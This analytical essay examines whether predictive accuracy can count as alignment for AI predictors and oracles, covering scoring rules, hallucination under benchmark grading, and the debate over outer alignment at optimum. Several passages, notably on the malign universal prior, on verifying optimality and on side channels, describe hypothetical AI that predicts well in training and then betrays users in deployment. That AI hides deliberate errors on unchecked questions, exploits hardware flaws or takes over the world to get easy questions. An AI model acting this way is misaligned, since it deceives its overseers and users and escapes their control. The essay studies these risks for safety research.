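# Predictive accuracy as the alignment criterion for predictors and oracles

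## Predictors, oracles and the claim that accuracy is alignment

A predictor is an AI system that outputs probabilities, forecasts or continuations of data and takes no other action. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Predictors are one kind of oracle, because every forecast answers a question. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them. Research on it deals mostly with systems that act in the world, where it is hard to state what people value in a form that a machine can follow. Predictors and oracles seem to avoid this problem. A predictor is built only to predict accurately, so perhaps it is aligned if and only if its predictions are accurate. This claim, the accuracy criterion, would make a separate account of the system's values unnecessary.

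### Systems that only predict or answer

A weather model is a familiar predictor. It takes in measurements of pressure, temperature and wind and returns figures such as a 70% chance of rain in a given town tomorrow. People then use these figures to decide whether to carry an umbrella or open a sluice gate.

A language model before further training, often called a base model, is a predictor of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other short strings of characters. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A user supplies opening words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one, appends it and repeats the process. Conditioning a predictor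 means giving it some text or facts and asking what follows from them.

Developers usually make a question-answering system by training a base model further, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Such a system is an oracle as long as it only answers questions. If someone connects the model to an email account or a command line, it can act and is no longer an oracle.

People hoped for several reasons that oracles would be safer than systems that act. *Thinking inside the box*, a journal article on controlling oracles, starts from the worry that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to flawed goals. An oracle could do this only through its answers. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein add in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle may be powerful enough to change the course of events and still be easier to align, because its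 domain is more limited. Prediction also seemed a simple aim. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use language models safely as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues judge that it is easier to get a system to pursue prediction than any other objective they know of. Prediction is also comparatively easy to check. Anyone can compare a rain forecast with the next day's weather, but there is no agreed test for whether an agent acted on good values.

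An oracle could still cause harm. *Thinking inside the box* found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. Hudson and Treutlein stress that people act on an oracle's answers, so an answer can change the events it describes.

### Training, loss and the senses of "aligned"

Developers train such a system rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce a number called the loss. For a predictor, the loss measures how far its predictions are from the right answers in the training data. Deployment is the use of the system after training, on questions that may differ from the ones it trained on.

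Alignment can fail at more than one point in this process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms, outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the fit between the loss and the programmers' intended goal. Suppose a weather service cares most about floods, but its loss counts a mistake about drizzle as heavily as a mistake about a flood. A model could then reach a low loss and still forecast floods badly. Inner alignment is the fit between the loss and whatever objective the trained system pursues, including outside training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Both "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" succeed in training, so in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may head competently for the wrong target.

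Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines alignment more narrowly. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

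This definition is a problem for at least the claim that a predictor is aligned only if it is accurate. A system could try its hardest to inform its operator and still be wrong because its data were poor. One could object that "trying" is an odd word for a weather model, and Christiano concedes that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximize it.

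### Three readings of the accuracy criterion

People who say that an accurate predictor is aligned may be talking about its loss, its outputs or the system itself, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

On the objective reading, a system that performed perfectly on a prediction loss would be safe. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a post on an alignment forum, defends a claim of this kind for many prediction tasks. It calls a loss "outer aligned at optimum" when every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. Such a claim has to be supported by argument, since existing models do not perform perfectly and tests on them help little. Someone must specify the loss, the right answers and the range of questions, work out what all the best-performing systems would have in common, and show that none of them would do harm. One commenter on the post objects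 that prediction is not yet a clearly specified target, because even with the loss settled, one needs a prior (a starting probability over the possibilities) to define the expected loss to minimize.

The behaviour reading, which drops the idealization, is that any accurate output is also the output an aligned system would have given. One can test this on particular cases by following what people did with accurate outputs and asking whether the operator would have wanted those outputs with full knowledge of the results. Inaccurate outputs need the same test, because the criterion also implies that they are misaligned. An honest best estimate from limited data that turns out to be wrong looks like an exception.

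On the system reading, a system that predicts accurately has the right aim, which is to predict, and no other goal that would show up later. Anyone who wants to rely on an oracle for answers nobody can check needs something like this to be true. A record of accurate answers cannot establish it alone, because two systems with different aims can give identical answers to every question asked so far. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that whether a system pursues an objective depends on its internal workings and cannot be settled by its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does not search for ways to do so, since its designer did the searching.

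Evidence for the system reading would therefore have to come from inspecting the system's internals, from its behaviour on inputs unlike those in training, or from an argument about which kinds of system training tends to produce. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are hopeful about predictors, but they say that a developer who knows only that a model was trained on a prediction task cannot safely use it for anything. They separate the training goal, which describes how the model should work internally, from the training rationale, which explains why training would produce such a model. Their training goal is a pure predictor, and it expressly excludes a deceptive agent that pretends to be one. So the objective reading could be true of a loss even if the system reading is false of a model trained on that loss.

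### Scoring a probability

All of these readings depend on what "accurate" means, which is not obvious for probabilities. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been the best one available. A scoring rule deals with this by assigning a loss to each combination of forecast and outcome, so that one can ask which forecast has the lowest average loss.

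Let *q* be the reported probability of rain, and let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Two rules are standard:

- Brier loss: (*q* − *y*)²
- Log loss: −log *q* if it rains, and −log(1 − *q*) if it does not

The log loss also applies to questions with many possible answers, such as which token comes next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. Developers train base language models to minimize this loss, usually calling it cross-entropy.

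Suppose now that the outcomes *x* have true probabilities *p*(*x*) and the model reports *q*(*x*). The expected log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The first sum on the right, with its minus sign, is the entropy of *p*. It measures the uncertainty in the question, which even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot avoid. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, which is zero when the report equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. The model cannot change the entropy, so it minimizes the expected loss only by reporting *q* = *p*.

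The Brier loss behaves the same way. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². No report can remove the first term, and the second grows with the distance between *q* and *p*.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and log losses are both strictly proper. The proofs of this hold the forecaster's probability *p* fixed while the reported probability *q* varies, so they assume that the report does not affect the outcome.

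The table gives the expected loss of three reports under four rules when the true chance of rain is 0.7. Logarithms are natural. The absolute loss is the distance between *q* and *y*. Right-or-wrong scoring turns the report into a yes or no by picking the outcome with the higher reported probability, and assigns a loss of 1 for a mistake.

| Reported chance | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute loss | Right-or-wrong loss |
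|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected Brier score for the report of 0.9, for example, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The honest report of 0.7 scores best under the Brier and log rules. Under the absolute loss, the forecaster scores best by claiming certainty, so a system trained on that loss would learn to exaggerate. Right-or-wrong scoring gives all three reports the same expected score, and would give a report of 0.51 that score too.

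Strictly proper scoring rules all give the best expected score to the true probability, but they can rank imperfect reports differently. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.99, and one forecaster reports 1 while another reports 0.8. Their expected Brier losses are 0.010 and 0.046, so the first forecaster does better under the Brier rule. Under the log rule, the first forecaster's expected loss is infinite, because the outcome they gave zero probability happens 1% of the time, while the second's is about 0.24. No real model reports the exact truth on every question, so a ranking of models by accuracy can depend on which scoring rule is used.

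### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use scoring to explain why language models confidently state plausible falsehoods. Different scoring rules apply at different stages of a model's development, and the paper identifies a source of error at each stage.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text and is scored by the log loss, which pushes it towards calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. The paper argues that a model meets a weaker version of this condition once training reaches a minimum of the loss. If the model still gave too much probability overall to the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss further.

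Calibration has a price where the data contain no pattern. Birthdays are the paper's main example. A model that has never met a certain person's birthday has to spread its probability over many dates, and a program that draws one of them will usually produce a false statement. The paper makes this precise by using the model as a classifier. Take an even mixture of valid statements and random false ones, and use the model's probabilities to sort them. Then

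error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the ratio is tiny, and if δ is small too, a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must often generate false ones. From a related theorem the authors conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This holds even when the training text is free of errors and includes examples of "I don't know". A perfect predictor of error-free text would generate no falsehoods, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. As forecasts, the spread-out probabilities are reasonable. The falsehood arises when a program draws one date and presents it as the answer.

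Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. But under the second rule, which most benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) follow, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. Whatever the model's beliefs, some answer has a chance of being correct, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but if it admits ignorance, it has none. Of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine graded this way. The tenth allowed partial credit, but even its rubric might rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

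OpenAI's published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show the effect. Its model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is more accurate by two percentage points, but if a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

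"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with confidence *c* then has an expected score of *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. This scoring rewards the model for being honest about whether its confidence is above the threshold. It elicits less information than the Brier or log loss, which reward reporting the confidence itself.

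In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple remedy for hallucination improves scores under different scoring rules. They had four models answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and made each model abstain whenever it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under plain accuracy, the remedy lowered every model's score: Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, GPT-5 from 0.49 to 0.42, Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.37 to 0.34. When the same responses were scored with a penalty of 1 for each error, the remedy raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated a penalty of 3 or 9 in the questions, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by never answering.

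A rerun of the comparison of two small models used GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and became the more accurate model, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Much of the apparent difference in accuracy came from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess.

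A stated penalty may still be wrong, because the right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. A predictor that reports full probabilities can leave this judgement to its users, who can apply a threshold that suits their case. An oracle that gives single answers needs a threshold before anyone can call it accurate, and choosing one means deciding how bad different errors are, so its accuracy criterion already includes a value judgement.

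## The argument that a perfect predictor has no room to steer

The best argument for the accuracy criterion supports its objective reading. To manipulate people through its answers, a system has to change some of them. If its answers were already the best possible, any change makes them less accurate. A predictor that never gives up accuracy therefore cannot be steering anyone. How much this argument proves depends on what counts as the best possible answer.

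### Optimal on every question

The argument uses Evan Hubinger's standard of outer alignment at optimum. Let *L*(*M*) be the loss of a model *M*, and let *L*\* be the lowest loss that any model could reach. The loss function meets the standard if every *M* with *L*(*M*) = *L*\* is aligned. It fails if even one of those models is misaligned, however unlikely training is to find that model.

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the test "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data". A footnote explains that this means a model with optimal loss "on all data points that it ever encounters". In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that a model could satisfy this by memorizing, since it will only ever encounter a finite number of data points, and suggested requiring the best answer to everything the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this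 was stronger than he needed and harder to define. He requires only the best answer to every input the model ever actually receives.

A giant lookup table would therefore be optimal if it held the right answer to every question people will ever ask it. This includes questions asked during deployment, so a model that is perfect in training but makes one mistake years later was never optimal in this sense. Knowing in advance which questions people will ask is a separate difficulty.

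### Why steering costs accuracy

In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, posted in January 2021, Lukas Finnveden disputes some of Hubinger's verdicts on proposals for safe AI. Hubinger had judged that imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model, was probably outer aligned. He judged two others probably misaligned because they rely on prediction: STEM AI, a system trained only on scientific and technical problems, and microscope AI, where people study what a trained predictor has learned instead of using its answers. Finnveden points out that imitating a person amounts to predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if prediction were misaligned in itself, imitation would be too.

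His positive argument has four steps:

1. To steer people through its answers, a system must give at least one answer that differs from its best prediction.
2. An optimal predictor gives the answer with the lowest loss to every question it ever meets.
3. If only one answer has the lowest loss, any other answer has a higher one.
4. A system that steers in this way is therefore not optimal.

Finnveden's example is a model that answers every STEM question correctly. If it changed any answer, that answer would be wrong, so it has no "wiggle room" to work against its users.

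The third step depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and a forecaster wants the town to open its sluice gate. Under the Brier rule, raising the forecast to 90% adds 0.04 to the expected loss, so an optimal forecaster cannot do it. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the forecaster could report 51% or 100%, whichever was more likely to get the gate opened, and still be optimal. So the argument needs a strictly proper scoring rule, or questions with a single correct answer. Finnveden notes that several predictions may be optimal when a prediction can affect what happens, and that one would then have to check all of them.

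The argument also holds only if the model reaches the exact optimum. Over a million rain forecasts, a single exaggeration from 70% to 90% adds 0.00000004 to the average Brier loss. A model can therefore score very well even if it exaggerated on the one day when the gate mattered.

### The universal prior and the agents it might contain

Hubinger's verdict on STEM AI and microscope AI came from his view that ideal prediction is Bayesian inference on the universal prior. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each a weight, its prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what was observed, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, includes every program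 that could have generated the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight.

A predictor of this kind comes with a guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives in a few lines. Let *μᵢ*(*x*) be the probability that hypothesis *i* gives to a whole sequence of observations *x*, and let *w*(*i*) be its prior weight. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

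*ξ*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*j*) *μⱼ*(*x*) ≥ *w*(*i*) *μᵢ*(*x*)

because the sum includes the term for *i* and no term is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log *ξ*(*x*) ≤ −log *μᵢ*(*x*) − log *w*(*i*)

The left side is the predictor's total log loss on the sequence, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of hypothesis *i*. The predictor's total loss therefore never exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by more than −log *w*(*i*), however long the sequence gets. If the true explanation is a program of 1,000 bits, with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than someone who knew the truth from the start.

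No real machine can have this guarantee for all computable patterns. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, adapted from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. There is also more than one universal prior, because a program's length depends on the programming language.

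Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, discussed in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), that the universal prior may be "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) explains how this could happen. The prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time. Suppose someone uses it to predict what a certain person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room, but both take a long description. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then locate the person's typing, since the universe might have a much shorter description. A third could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and take its output from them. If the laws of that universe are simple enough, the third program may be the shortest.

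The inhabitants of the other universe may have goals. They could work out that programs containing them contribute to predictions made elsewhere, and look for the places in their universe where a short program would read its output. By writing correct predictions there, they would keep the weight of those programs high. Once someone relies on the prior for a decision that matters to the inhabitants, such as which computer program to run next, the inhabitants would write a different prediction.

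Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later switches need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. The program only specifies a universe, and its inhabitants arrive at the plan to switch by themselves.

Xu also gives figures for the argument, though he says he is unsure of them. His sample universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method for reading the output would fit into about 16 bytes, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this sort. Picking out an important decision that someone makes with a particular universal prior might take a million bytes, so the universe takes up very little of the available length. If the inhabitants care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand,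 they can also favour those cases by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which is worth 30 to 40 bits of program length.

Christiano retold the argument about five years after his first post, in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critique of that post. He describes a very old civilization that discovers its physics amounts to a tiny computer program. It concludes that it may exist only as a hypothesis in someone else's calculation, and uses a small part of its resources to influence that calculation. Even if the probability of such an attempt were only 1%, this would add about 7 bits to the hypothesis's description length. Since the civilization cannot know which part of its world a program would read, it writes its predictions in many forms at once, from giant structures to extremely energetic experiments, and never learns whether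 any of them worked.

His critic thinks this ignorance defeats the plan, because intelligence can't improve a guess about an output rule that leaves no evidence. Christiano answers that the honest hypothesis has the same problem, because very few of the ways to read data out of a universe pick out one particular camera on Earth. A civilization trying to be read can cover many of the other ways, so it has better odds than a camera that nobody built for that purpose.

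Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved from scepticism to partial agreement. The universal prior does not include the assumption that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts, so extra bits are needed to specify that its data come from a decision-maker's sensors and not, say, from the inside of a star. Simulators would only target decision-makers, so their hypothesis does not need most of those bits. But Wyeth also lists many conditions for the attack. The simulators' universe must be simple and must evolve life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals trying the same thing. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

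The argument may also matter for machines that cannot run the universal prior. Xu mentions that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, whose training also favours some explanations of the data over others. A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the attack needs only three things: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would want. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also believes that the part about Solomonoff's method can be replaced by something more general. All of this remains speculation about systems far stronger than any a person could test. But even if there are no simulators, the accuracy criterion has a problem, because any method that chooses among explanations by their past accuracy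 may choose one that has its own aim and has had no reason to act on it yet.

### An outer or an inner problem

If perfect prediction is inference on the universal prior, and that prior is malign, then even a perfect predictor is dangerous and the prediction loss is at fault. Finnveden rejects the first premise because different universal priors make different predictions and so cannot all be perfect. In a footnote, Hubinger requires optimal loss on all the data the model ever encounters, and a prior influenced by scheming agents loses some accuracy when those agents act. The prior that does best on all the data loses no accuracy this way, so Finnveden argues that it will be aligned even if almost all universal priors are malign.

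He concludes that a malign prior is a failure of inner alignment. Researchers already worry that training might produce a model that seeks power, predicts the training data correctly so that training keeps it, and betrays its users after deployment. A malign hypothesis that gains weight in a Bayesian predictor behaves the same way. In both cases the loss would have penalized the betrayal, but the learning process selected the wrong candidate before the betrayal happened.

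One commenter on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* objected that the post changes the definition of outer alignment because the current one is too hard to meet. Finnveden agreed that he was mostly clarifying terminology, but said that Hubinger's footnote already implied his conclusion. The commenter accepted the label "inner" but added that a problem can be both inner and outer. They also disputed that the footnote rules out malign priors, since we might be living in a simulation ourselves. Finnveden answered that an accurate predictor in a simulated world would not be falling prey to anything, because the simulators would control everything in that world whatever the predictor said.

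"Optimal" has two meanings in this exchange. An optimal prediction can be the one that best matches what actually happens, or the best one anybody could make from the data so far. Finnveden's argument works for the first meaning, but he concedes that it fails for the second. He expects a system to be misaligned if it predicts the next data point by how often that point would follow the training data across all possible universes, for the reasons Christiano and Xu give. Developers can only build systems that predict from finite data, so the second meaning is closer to their situation.

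Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, reached Finnveden's conclusion with a shorter argument. He argued that inference on the universal prior is a process of learning, whereas the definition concerns the loss at the optimum, which could be taken to mean the limit of infinite data. In that limit the method is not malign in the usual sense, whichever programming language defines the prior. The mathematics supports this claim, since, as Sterkenburg explains, the predictions of such a mixture converge with probability one to the true probabilities if the process generating the data is among the hypotheses. But Shah added that people worry that malign agents might take over after some finite amount of data, making the infinite limit irrelevant.

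An example shows how much damage the guarantee allows. Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses left, one true and one malign, and the malign one starts with about a billion (2³⁰) times the weight of the true one. They make the same predictions except on three important questions. On each, the true hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, and the malign one gives it about 1 in 1,000 (2⁻¹⁰).

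| Important question | Weight of malign hypothesis relative to true one, beforehand | Probability the predictor gives to what happens | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 bits |
| Second | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 bits |
| Third | 1,000 | 0.002 | 9 bits |

The two hypotheses reach equal weight only after the third disaster. The total excess loss is 29 bits, within the guaranteed maximum of 30. This adds about 0.00003 bits to the average loss over a million forecasts.

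Commenters on Wyeth's post argued over this point. One trusted a version of the method that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, because its total error has the same kind of bound. Another replied that a hidden agent also predicts extremely well on average and can choose when to make its deliberate mistakes. It could make false predictions about options that people are then unlikely to choose, so nobody would find out. The second commenter is right about the bound, because a limit on the total error does not restrict which questions the errors fall on.

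Another critic of Finnveden's post, whose objection that prediction is not a defined target without a prior came up earlier, also considered the case where the target is defined as Finnveden proposes, as the average loss on whatever data the system will actually meet. The critic grants that it is then technically true that prediction is outer aligned, at least in the sense of not being malign, though it hardly expresses human values. But the critic says that "prediction is the whole inner alignment problem", because the system must still predict well on data that nobody has seen yet. If developers could solve that problem, they could also foresee which models would turn on them and penalize those models during training.

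This assessment seems right. Finnveden's label is reasonable, and it is useful to know that the loss never rewards a betrayal on the question where it happens. But attributing the danger to the learning process instead of the loss does not reduce it. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* separates a model's aims from its competence, but a prediction loss records both kinds of failure the same way, as a worse score on some question.

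### Easy questions, side channels and safe outputs

Shah also objected that if optimal performance means the lowest total loss over the whole history of the world, a predictor could do best by taking over the world and feeding itself questions with known answers. Finnveden agreed that this would be plausible and proposed a different standard. Under it, a model performs optimally if it correctly predicts every word that people ask it to predict, so it gains nothing by getting easier questions later.

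Finnveden thinks ordinary training works this way too. A certain answer might always bring a small penalty but cause the training procedure to supply ten easy questions next. Each time the model gives that answer, training makes it less likely to do so again, so he expects it to stop eventually. Shah thought he agreed about the standard training method, but with little confidence. He expected the opposite in some setups where an outer process also adjusts the training settings, since that process might select for whatever led to easier questions.

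Even with this standard, the argument covers only the system's answers. A system might also affect the world through a side channel, meaning any route other than its intended output, such as a security hole in the software that runs it. For any optimal predictor, one can describe a second that gives the same answers, and so has the same loss, but also exploits such a hole to take control of the computer. Hubinger's definition covers every possible model at the optimum, so a loss that depends only on answers would fail to meet it because of the second model.

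Finnveden deliberately leaves side channels out of the definition because, he says, including them would make any model with powerful side channels outer misaligned, even if it had no incentive to use them. He also suspects that supervised learning, which trains a model on questions with given answers, does not normally encourage any particular use of side channels. He may be right, but this is a claim about which models training tends to produce, and the no-room argument was attractive because it seemed to need no such claim. The bounds on total error also leave out side channels, since they treat hypotheses as programs that only output predictions. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that a real program could try to trick the hardware it runs on.

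Shah doubted that "aligned" was the right word even for a system without side channels. He wrote that designers can make a system safe either by choosing its outputs so that no unsafe action exists, or by building a system that has unsafe actions available and does not take them. In the first case, he thought it meaningless to ask whether the system is aligned, because even a model that wanted to kill as many people as possible would be harmless if none of its possible outputs could hurt anyone.

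He tested the word "aligned" on an image classifier. He imagined a loss that swaps the correct labels for dogs and cats, and even rewards labelling humans as gorillas. If a perfect classifier on this loss is still aligned, the word means very little. If it is not, the original loss is not outer aligned either, because someone could surely improve its categories too. Finnveden would call the bad classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for not applying the word at all.

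Shah was more comfortable with "aligned at optimum" for a loss that scores each answer separately and also rewards the work people built the system to do. He still attributed the safety to the narrow scoring, and did not expect the strategy to work more generally. The no-room argument establishes that a perfect predictor does not distort its answers, which is closer to safety than to intent alignment. The predictor may not be trying to help anyone, and its undistorted answers may not always be good for the people who receive them.

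### Why nobody can check for a perfect score

To rely on the argument, a developer would have to know that the model is optimal, which Finnveden says is really hard to tell. Agents in a malign prior can do well on the training data and held-out test data, and give up accuracy only in deployment. A test can miss rare failures even if nothing is hiding them. If a model distorts one answer in a million, a random test of 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing no distorted answer. A larger test does not help if the model can recognize the important questions and the developers cannot reproduce them.

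For most questions about the future, developers can measure a predictor's average log loss, but they rarely know how much of it is unavoidable. A rain forecaster with an average log loss of 0.61 would be perfect if every day had a 70% chance of rain. If the weather were more predictable than that, the same score would leave room for improvement, and therefore also for steering. Comparing two models shows which is better, but the better one may still fall short of the optimum. For questions with known answers, such as sums, the lowest possible loss is zero, but people least need an oracle for those.

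## What counts as the right answer

Every loss function compares predictions with a target, which is whatever the developers count as the right answer. The target may be a rain gauge's reading, a doctor's diagnosis or the next word on a web page. The argument that a perfect predictor has no freedom to steer applies only to predictions of the chosen target. It rules out distorted predictions of the rain gauge's reading, but if the gauge stands under a tree, even a perfect prediction of its reading can be wrong about the rainfall.

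### Four sources of labels

In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden sorts prediction tasks by the source of their correct answers, because the meaning of "optimal" depends on that source.

When a program can check the answer, such as who won a game of chess, Finnveden considers optimal performance unambiguous. But it is unambiguous only relative to the program, which may have faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems whose grading program compares each formula with a reference formula. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The model GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the program gave the model no credit. To be perfect by this program's standard, a system would have to solve the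 problem and also guess how the reference answer was written.

In other tasks, the right answer is what actually happens. A model might predict everything a certain camera will record, and anyone can later compare the prediction with the recording. A perfect predictor outputs the actual recording or, if the standard allows for uncertainty, the best probabilities for it. Finnveden doesn't think the choice between these matters much, though he warns that a prediction may influence the recording.

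The right answer is harder to define when a system predicts human labels, because people usually stop labelling examples once the system is in use. Finnveden therefore takes the right answer to be what the labeller would have said if asked the new question. Labellers are somewhat unpredictable, so a perfect predictor outputs a probability for each label they might give.

In the fourth case, GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, learned from existing text without labels. Finnveden explains how this differs from human labelling with notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let *x* be the input and *y* the output. In human labelling, the target is *p*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if someone hands *x* to a labeller and nothing else about the world changes, whereas in text prediction it is *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* in texts where *x* occurs. Given the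 words "Hi I'm Lukas and", GPT-3 has to infer that the writer is probably called Lukas and is introducing himself. Under the first formula, it would have to predict what a random person would say on finding that they had just typed those words.

Most prompts that people give a language model appear nowhere in existing text, so there is no recorded continuation to compare with the model's output. Finnveden considers three ways to define the right probabilities. He rejects the first, the universal prior updated on the training text, because it is probably malign. The second, how people themselves would generalize from the text, gives no standard for systems that predict much better than people. His preferred definition starts from a past moment, such as the creation of the internet, and considers all the ways history could have gone from there through quantum chance. It keeps the histories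 in which someone had trained the same model on the same text by 2020, and scores the model on text that the researchers in those histories had left out of training. He admits this is contrived. Even if it works, a perfect predictor still outputs what people would have written, whether or not it is true.

The table applies the four cases to one question: does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?

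| Source of the label | Possible target | Output of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The answer stored in a quiz program | The stored answer, even if it is wrong |
| The world | Diagnoses in a group of knuckle-crackers over ten years | The diagnoses, or the best probabilities for them |
| A human | The label a hired worker would give | 30% "yes", if 30% of such workers believe it |
| None | The words that follow the question in web text | A probability for each continuation, including the myth |

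Only the second target depends on what happens to people's joints, and even that one depends on how well doctors diagnose arthritis.

Answer keys written by experts can also contain many errors. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. The physicists reviewed 152 such cases from three benchmarks drawn from published exercises and examinations, and attributed 148 to faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and four to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of original questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the review also cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. To score 100% on the original tests, a system would have had to reproduce the mistakes in their answer keys.

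### Swapped labels

Shah's test with dogs and cats separates the choice of target from how accurately a classifier matches it. A perfect classifier trained with the "dog" and "cat" labels swapped matches its target on every image, so it counts as aligned under the accuracy criterion, even though anyone who relied on it would be wrong every time.

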